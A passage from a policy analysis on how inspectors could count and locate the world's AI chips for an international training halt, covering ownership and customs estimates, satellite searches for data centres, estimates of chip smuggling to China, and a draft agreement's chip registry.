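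Inspectors inside SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants could count new chips themselves. The draft agreement gives China a reason to admit them, because any factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This incentive does not help with counting chips made before the inspectors arrived. Chinese records would be the only complete source for earlier chips that contain only Chinese parts.

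## Tracing chips to owners, countries and buildings

Even a perfect production count would give inspectors only a total, and they also need to know where the chips are. To find out, they must either ask the owners or find the buildings themselves. Researchers using public sources have tried three methods, each of which misses different chips: dividing chip sales among buyers, estimating each country's share from customs records, and searching for data centres one by one.

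### Dividing sales among buyers

Epoch AI's ownership data start from its estimates of total chip sales, which the researchers then divide among buyers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the evidence they use, including remarks by Nvidia and other sellers, analysts' published estimates and press reports of large purchases. Chips that a company designs for its own use, such as most of Google's TPUs, are simple to assign. For Nvidia and AMD, the researchers have to estimate each customer's share:

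chips owned = total sales × customer's share

Nvidia's total sales and each customer's share of them are both uncertain. If Nvidia had sold 12 million H100e and one customer had bought 15% to 20% of them, that customer would own between 1.8 million and 2.4 million. The shares are least certain for early purchases, including those by most hyperscalers before 2024 and by Oracle before 2025.

Using this method, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to split the whole stock of 20.2 million H100e by owner. Named companies owned 15.7 million, Chinese companies as a group owned 1.12 million, and everyone else owned 3.36 million.

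The Chinese group includes nearly all of Huawei's chips and the slower chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally in China, but no smuggled chips. Epoch AI does not break the group down by company, so an inspector could not tell from these figures which Chinese company to ask for an address.

Many of the owners in the "everyone else" group are well known. The most important are probably the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, and an H100 draws 700 watts, so CoreWeave could run about 600,000 H100s:

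850,000,000 watts ÷ 2 ÷ 700 ≈ 600,000

That would be almost a fifth of the group. The group also includes research laboratories, ordinary companies that buy their own chips, and dozens of smaller neoclouds. Some of the chips belong to "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of them. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

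The 15.7 million H100e counted as "traced" is an estimate, and nobody followed individual chips from Nvidia to owners such as Microsoft. The 3.36 million without a named owner is what remains after subtracting the estimates for named owners from the total, so it includes all the errors in those estimates. If the named companies owned 5% less than Epoch AI thinks, another 785,000 H100e would have no named owner.

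### Rented chips, joint ventures and overseas sites

A chip's owner is often not its user, and both may be based outside the country where the chip is running. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, but Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. A cluster of 100,000 chips could therefore have a neocloud as its owner, Microsoft as its tenant and an AI developer as its user. The inventory would show 300,000 chips if all three listed the cluster, and none if each left the listing to the others.

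Several companies can also own the same chips. Outside investors or the data centre's builder may own a share through a joint venture, as at some of xAI's sites and at Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. Epoch AI assigns these chips to the technology company that controls them, regardless of the legal details. This also makes sense for a halt, because what matters is who could start a training run.

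American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent chips outside China, which Epoch AI does not count as Chinese chips. An inventory needs to record location as well as owner, because inspectors can enter a building only if the host government lets them. They could not visit an American company's cluster in a country that had not joined the halt, even if the company had declared it.

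Investigators can sometimes trace chips to a company without learning who controls it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. At an assumed $40,000 per H100, including a share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 chips, four times as many as a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires.

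### Estimating national shares from customs records

Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country the chips are in, but in October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate estimate based on customs and domestic production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18% in the rest of the world.

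The basic sum behind any estimate of this kind is:

chips that stay in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

Customs officers classify goods by product code and don't record AI chips separately. One code, HS 854231, covers processors and controllers of every kind. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under that code at $356 billion in 2022. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and servers in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, or about 3% of that. World Trade Atlas, a website on trade statistics, warns that the codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

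Many AI chips also cross their last border inside a server, which customs officers record as a computer. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates how much of the trade in all types of chips is hidden in this way. The United States used about $156 billion worth of chips in 2024, made $68 billion worth and recorded only $40 billion of imports:

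156 − 68 − 40 = 48

Roughly $50 billion of chips therefore entered the country inside phones, cars, computers and other goods. Miller estimated the first figure by assuming that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips because it has about a quarter of the world's economy. This method would fail for AI chips, which are far more concentrated in the United States.

Chips can cross several borders before they reach a user. Some American companies make chips at home, send them to Malaysia or Mexico for packaging and then import them again. Vietnam imports more chips than the United States does, but most of them leave again as packaged chips or inside phones. Hong Kong and mainland China report their trade separately, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to the mainland appears twice in world export totals. Partly because of this double counting, recorded chip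 exports came to about $800 billion in 2023, while worldwide chip sales were $627 billion even in 2024.

Suppose a Taiwanese exporter sends $1 billion of AI chips to Malaysia, where an assembler builds them into servers worth $1.3 billion and ships them to the United States. Someone who checked only the trade code for processors would wrongly conclude that all the chips were in Malaysia. Including the code for computers would place the chips in the United States, but it would also count office computers that contain no AI chips.

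Estimating the number of chips from the value of imports involves the same uncertainty about prices as estimating it from company accounts. At $2.6 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, $1 billion of imports would be 286 to 385 racks, or 52,000 to 70,000 H100e. If the servers contained older chips, the figure would be different.

Even so, the estimate of China's share from customs and production data, about 10%, agrees fairly well with the ownership data. Chinese companies' legal purchases came to just over 5% of the stock at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises the total to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9%. This is only mild support, because the two estimates cover different periods and come from the same organisation.

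Customs data also depend on honest paperwork at both ends of a shipment. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Even with a correct national total, inspectors would not know which building to visit.

### Finding data centres from permits and satellite images

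The search for a data centre usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in the state. They looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in a business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

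A large warehouse can look much like a data centre from above, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Substations are easy to recognise in the United States, but in China they are often inside a building.

Permits provide details that images cannot. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments publish these online. A permit gives the number of generators and their power, and the application often includes blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Companies also publish some figures themselves. For example, Crusoe, a data-centre developer, published the power capacity and number of GPUs for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses.

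If the number of chips at a site is not public, the researchers estimate it from the cooling equipment. They calculate how much heat the equipment can remove, use that to estimate how much power the computers can use, and divide the result by the power each chip uses. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit for the building implied almost exactly the same figure.

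The next step depends on the type of chip. A GB200 chip draws about 1,200 watts, and the rest of the server and the network raise that by a factor of 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of power for its computers could therefore run:

100,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

That is about 121,000 H100e. Other chips can provide far less computing for the same power. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, while Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which uses Trainium2 chips, has about 790. The researchers usually infer the chip type from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter, so a wrong guess could change a site's total by more than half.

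Epoch AI finds that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with an estimated one million H100e, the range is about 710,000 to 1.4 million. Its errors are occasionally larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. For an inventory, though, the hard part is finding the address, because inspectors can count the chips once they are inside.

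### How much of the stock has an address

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% is out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI's data covered about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% in September, with 86 sites. The share had reached 46% by 3 December, and the database now has 99 sites.

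This much progress in one year shows how much a small research group can find by searching harder. The 46% figure is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, because Epoch AI has to estimate both the computing power at the sites it has found and the world total.

The largest sites make up much of the coverage. The top five together have about 4.9 million H100e, more than a tenth of the 42 million that chip companies had sold by the end of September 2026. The largest, Colossus 2, now has an estimated 1.475 million, up from an earlier 1.11 million. Each further percentage point of coverage will take more work because the remaining sites are smaller.

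Epoch AI believes that its data omits many data centres below 100 megawatts and that together these could hold a significant amount of computing power. The data also omits most sites that opened before 2024. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Outside the United States, the researchers often have no permits to consult.

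A search for data centres will also miss chips that nobody has installed, because a warehouse of boxed chips needs no cooling towers. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. That is twice the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Why China is harder to map

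An older dataset shows how uneven public information can be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. It includes systems that, when they started up, had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system. Its main sources were company announcements, the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Epoch AI's data on notable models.

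"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates that its dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Measured by 16-bit performance, the United States has about 75% of the dataset's total and China about 15%. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, which also count faster 8-bit arithmetic on chips that support it. By that measure, the United States has 850,000 and China 110,000.

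The average coverage conceals large differences between chips and between companies:

| Chips or owner | Share that the dataset covers |
|---|---|
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| All H100s and H200s | 20% to 37% |
| Google's TPUs | Less than 4% |
| ByteDance's Hopper chips | 3% |
| Nvidia chips designed for China | About 2% |
| Tencent's Hopper chips | None |

Nvidia's customers like to announce their new clusters, and Nvidia benefits from the publicity. Google has little reason to publicise chips it uses itself. Chinese companies have reason to keep quiet, because US sanctions followed several Chinese supercomputer announcements. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022.

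When Chinese organisations do announce a system, they often omit the type and number of chips. Some give a performance figure without stating the number format, which can change the figure by a factor of two or more. Others report only the number of server racks, or one total for several separate data centres. A combined total helps estimate the national stock but doesn't show an inspector which buildings hold the chips.

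Pilz and colleagues think their dataset covers 10% to 20% of China's computing power, about the same share as for the United States. This figure relies on a market research firm's estimate of the Chinese total, so its accuracy depends on that estimate. China's share of the dataset rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15%, and Pilz and colleagues cannot say whether the peak was real or came from gaps in the data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats public figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound and leaves China out of its chart of planned capacity because little information is available.

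Researchers can still study individual Chinese sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its computing power at 7% of Colossus 2's. That is about 80,000 to 100,000 H100e, depending on the figure used for Colossus 2, and is enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. In July 2026, only three of the 60 or so largest sites in Epoch AI's data were Chinese. China probably has fewer giant data centres, but smaller ones are also harder to find.

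### The gap that matters most

The table combines the three kinds of tracing. The rows refer to different dates, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Traced by | What outsiders can say | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, end of 2025 | 78% belongs to named companies and just over 5% to Chinese companies as a group | No names for the other 17% |
| Country, since 2022 | 72% is in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% elsewhere | Estimates from trade and production data, with no link to particular chips |
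| Address, December 2026 | 46% is at identified sites (90% interval 30% to 79%) | No address for the other 54% |

The largest gap is in the chips' addresses, but much of it would be easy to fill. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips and know where their own data centres are. If their governments joined a halt, the companies could hand over lists of addresses within days.

The missing owners are a more serious problem, because inspectors can't ask for an address if they don't know whom to ask. Hiding 9% of the 3.36 million H100e in the "everyone else" group would be enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and hiding less than 1% would be enough for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of these owners are also small, so their sites are more likely to be too small for satellite searches to find reliably.

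Knowing who owns the chips helps less if a government is organising the cheating. The government could order a well-known company to leave a site off its list, and public estimates of each company's chips are too imprecise to reveal the omission. The 90% interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. That 1.4 million range is larger than the estimated computing power of Stargate Abilene, the second-largest known AI data centre. Inspectors would therefore need to find buildings independently, which public researchers are least able to do in China.

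Sales records from AI server makers could supply many of the missing names. But they list only the first buyer, and the owner of a small cluster can resell it without telling the manufacturer.

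## Chips missing from the records

Some chips disappear from the records because people smuggle them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet prosecutors, journalists and researchers keep finding evidence of banned chips there. Other chips drop out of the records because they break, sit in storage or change hands. A baseline inventory would have to deal with both kinds of gap from the start.

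### Estimating how many chips smugglers took to China

Grunewald and Fist (2025) explain why nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). US chip companies often don't know where their chips end up. Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, so companies have little reason to investigate their customers closely. The US agency that enforces the rules had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from known cases.

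Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two models, one starting from chips that left lawful supply chains and the other from chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

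The supply-side model begins with a list of allegations from court cases and the press, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that computing power: one involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e), the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). The model then adjusts the total:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

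Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. It takes off roughly another 20% for inaccurate reports. With the middle of each range, about 153,000 H100e remain:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The last step depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
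|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full model has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same spread as this table. The detection rate therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Epoch AI bases its middle value of 25% partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. But a lawyer interviewed for *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) said that most investigations take years, so the detection rate is probably lowest for the newest and fastest chips.

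The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, while users arrange the rest themselves. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, for example, the total for the year would be:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

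The main weakness is the estimate of sales per seller, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. The model's total for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the simulated results of the two models, giving more weight to the supply side. Averaging narrows the range, because a high result from one model is often averaged with a low result from the other. It also raises the low end of the combined interval to 290,000, above the low end of either model's own interval. This approach treats the models' errors as unrelated, but both models rely on press reports and may count some of the same chips, so the low end is less certain than the interval suggests.

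### How far the other estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had thought it about as likely as not that the number would exceed 12,500. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

| Median estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval for both years |
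|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The totals are closer when counted in physical chips, at 378,000 and 466,000. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about chip type. Epoch AI assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were the faster Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

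This agreement is weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model takes its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. Only the supply-side model uses much separate evidence, and it depends on a guess about detection. As another check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

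Even 290,000 H100e, the low estimate, would be enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP if one owner had all the chips. But many went to separate buyers. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The 300 H100s in a single order could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days.

Besides the chips that went to China, nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia over six months despite US sanctions, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Grunewald and Fist.

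### Megaspeed: 136,000 imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed, whose ownership C4ADS had trouble working out, rents out AI computing in Southeast Asia. Its case is the nearest thing to a public test of an AI chip inventory. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, a figure that Crypto News Navigator says comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

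The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips were Blackwells, which makes them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

The gap does not prove the chips went to China. Some may have been in storage. Press reports cited in a letter by the US senator Tom Cotton (2025) said American officials had found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The customs total and Nvidia's catalogue may also refer to different dates. An Nvidia spokesperson reportedly said the company had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export law seriously. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs.

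The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which in practice cuts them off from American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place.

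On 1 December 2026 Reuters described internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. That total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used all the equipment. Chips can be hard to count even from a company's own records. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, lists an order for 249 "computing modules" with GB300 chips at $804 million. That is $3.2 million each, about the price of a rack of 72 chips, so the order was probably for about 18,000 chips. Another entry covers 2,248 "computing modules" for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered the same number of H200 servers, which normally have eight chips each. "Module" therefore seems to mean 72 chips in one entry and eight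 in another.

A third entry gives no number of machines at all, only 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). A GB300 rack performs about 180 petaflops in 16-bit numbers, and

249 × 180 = 44,820

This entry and the order for 249 modules almost certainly describe the same racks, so someone adding up the records could easily count them twice. Mistaking the petaflops figure for an 8-bit speed would give only half of the racks' 45,000 H100e.

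The investigators in this case knew the company and its main sites, and they could ask the manufacturer for its sales records. Eighteen months after the visit, no one appears to have publicly explained where the other 50,000 GPUs are.

### Supermicro and the evidence in trade records

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. One of them, company co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Gerut. The indictment does not name the company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips.

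It is less clear how many of them reached China. Epoch AI finds that the indictment explicitly claims this for only $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) gives $150 million for the same two months. Prosecutors also allege that the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers could not store or use so many.

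That allegation suggests a simple test for an inventory, which is to compare each buyer's purchases with its buildings. If half the chips were B200s, which draw about 1,000 watts each, and half were H100s, which draw 700 watts, the chips alone would need 68 megawatts. With cooling and other equipment, the buyer would need a data centre of roughly 136 megawatts, large enough to find from satellite images. Inspectors could spot a mismatch of that size without tracing individual chips.

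Public documents show far less. In September 2026, C4ADS reported that its search of Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data had found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together, the two findings amount to roughly 500 chips, about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled to China. C4ADS says its figures are almost certainly too low, because it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

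National trade totals suggest a much larger flow of smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI calls consistent with more than $3 billion of chip smuggling. If the $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro servers, it would equal about 180,000 H100e.

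The mismatch could have an innocent cause. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to a dealer in a third country, who resold them to China, Malaysia's and China's records would disagree even if everyone had filled in the forms correctly. Adding the $3.2 billion to the other cases could also count some chips more than once, since the same chips may appear in several of them.

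### Broken, spare and resold chips

Suppose inspectors knew exactly how many chips factories had made and found 5% fewer in the world's data centres. Some of the missing chips would be in landfill. To work out how many, inspectors would need to know how often AI chips fail, and the public evidence on that is poor.

One large training run gives a rough upper estimate of how many chips fail permanently each year. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, GPU faults interrupted training about 250 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost these chips at a rate of about 10% a year. A restart or repair fixes many such faults, so the permanent loss rate is probably well below 10%, but it is hard to tell how far below.

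The next table shows how much this matters for the 42 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026. Sales have grown so fast that the average unit of computing power is only about 13 months old, so losses are still small. If a halt also stopped production, the stock would age and losses would build up.

| Chips lost for good each year | Lost so far (H100e) | Lost after three more years without new chips (H100e) |
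|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 5% | 2.2 million | 7.9 million |
| 10% | 4.1 million | 14.4 million |

The difference between a 1% and a 5% failure rate is 1.7 million H100e, more than the top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling. An owner could hide chips by reporting them as broken, and the failure rate would still be plausible. Inspectors would need to see the broken parts, as with factory scrap.

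Nvidia told Gerut that it does not service illegally diverted systems, but Cotton writes that a cottage industry in China now repairs them. The same workshops could presumably also repair broken chips that an owner had written off.

Old chips also go to new users. CNAS assumed in its model that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, which Nvidia had released four years earlier. A cloud company that replaces its A100s may sell them legally to a university or a smaller firm. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Such a rule would help track future sales, but owners would still have to reconstruct the records of earlier ones.

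Data-centre operators keep spare chips to replace failed ones quickly. If 2% of the stock were spares, 840,000 H100e would be on shelves, where neither a power meter nor a satellite would detect them. Chips in transit are even harder to locate. At the end of 2025, 4 million to 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, and some of these were on ships, on trucks or in customs warehouses. The buyer and the seller might both list chips in transit, or neither might, as with rented chips.

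### When a government doesn't know what it has

Governments in Southeast Asia have been honestly unsure where some AI chips went, a possibility that plans for a halt tend to overlook when they treat an incomplete declaration as a lie. In 2025, Singapore charged three men over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. The minister, K. Shanmugam, said it was not known for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, and Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for more information (Fortune, 2025). That same month, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). By June, Malaysia was checking press reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia (Fortune, 2025).

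If Malaysia had been required to declare its chips that summer, it would have depended largely on what data-centre operators chose to report. Operators may soon have better information. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, Nvidia announced in November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States must prove the location of the GPUs they rent out.

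The threat of sanctions is a weaker deterrent when a government doesn't know about some of the chips in its country. The threat gives the government a reason to look for them, but it can't declare chips it doesn't know about. A government that does know about undeclared chips could also pretend that it didn't. If inspectors found 1,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, the host government could blame a private owner, and the inspectors might be unable to show that officials had known.

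China is probably better placed than most countries to find its smuggled chips. Selling them is legal there, dealers advertise them openly, and some purchases appear in the government's own records. But other governments could not check its count. A declaration of 300,000 smuggled H100e would fall within Epoch AI's interval and might be complete, but if the true total were 660,000, the undeclared 360,000 would be more than enough for a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

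## What each party would declare, and by when

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist, but only the owners can fully list what they have and where it is. Most proposals for an international agreement therefore include a registry of chip locations, including seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

### One line for each chip

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a party's register to cover every group of chips above the 16-H100e threshold and to list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers "where available" and the links between them. An inspector would also need to know who owns each chip, who operates it, what state it is in, and the date on which all this information was correct. The table sets out a declaration with all of these fields.

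| Field | Why inspectors need it | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Gives the chip's speed and memory | Low |
| Serial number | Stops one chip from standing in for another | Low for one chip, but a full list reveals a company's purchases |
| Owner | Shows whom to ask if the chip disappears | Commercial |
| Operator | Shows who could start a training run on it | Commercial, or military if the operator is an army |
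| Address, down to the room | Tells inspectors where to go | Military, because it can also guide an attack |
| State: running, stored, broken or in transit | Explains why a chip draws no power or is not at its address | Commercial, because it reveals unsold stock and failure rates |
| Links to other chips | Shows how large a run the group could carry out | Commercial, and military at some sites |
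| Date and time | Makes all the lists describe the same moment | None |

The operator of the building should file the entry for each chip, because the operator can read the serial number. If the owner and any tenant then confirm the entry, a rented chip will appear once, instead of three times or not at all.

The chip model matters partly because, under the draft, a group of chips also needs monitoring if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Ten H200s count as only 10 H100e but have 1,410 gigabytes, so their owner would have to declare them.

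The words "where available" leave a loophole. An owner with 1,000 unnumbered chips could show inspectors the same chips in one city on Monday and in another on Friday. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each leading chip a digital or physical ID during production, but this would help only with new chips. For older ones, inspectors could put numbered seals on servers, which would give every chip inside a traceable number. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes similar seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on containers of nuclear material to show whether anyone has opened the container.

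Existing export records can't replace the date and state fields. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that US export filings add up everything shipped to a customer and do not show what the customer has now. The filings can still support a declaration, along with invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts.

The list would be small enough to fit on a phone, because thirty million lines of 200 characters each would take up about 6 gigabytes.

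### The rules in the 2025 draft

Each party would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It would have to send this list to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the inspections, and update it at least every 90 days. Parties would not be allowed to split up a cluster to get it under the threshold.

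Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could encourage the move by buying the chips or subsidising the electricity.

Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Advance notice matters more for chips than for nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that border officials can detect nuclear material by its radioactivity but have no such way to detect chips.

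Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission. These rules would guard against false reports of scrap, but if 5% of a stock of 42 million H100e failed each year, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of about 40,000 H100e a week.

The 120-day deadline applies to every covered cluster, but the drafters' plan for carrying it out allows two years for the smallest. The next table compares that plan with how long a cluster would need to exceed the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

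| Clusters larger than (H100e) | Registered by | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely track the training times, so the smallest cluster in each row would be registered at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters in the same row could finish much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100e would not have to be registered until Day 10 but could reach the limit in 1.3 days. Ten clusters of 100 H100e working together could finish in about 12 days, long before their Day 100 deadline.

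A higher training limit would make the timetable much easier to meet. At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100e would need 117 days to reach it, so the 120-day deadline would come at most three days too late for any cluster up to that size.

### Who would feed the registry

The idea of a registry predates the draft. In February 2024 the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* publicised a report that proposed tracking chips bound for AI supercomputers. Later proposals differ mainly in who supplies the information.

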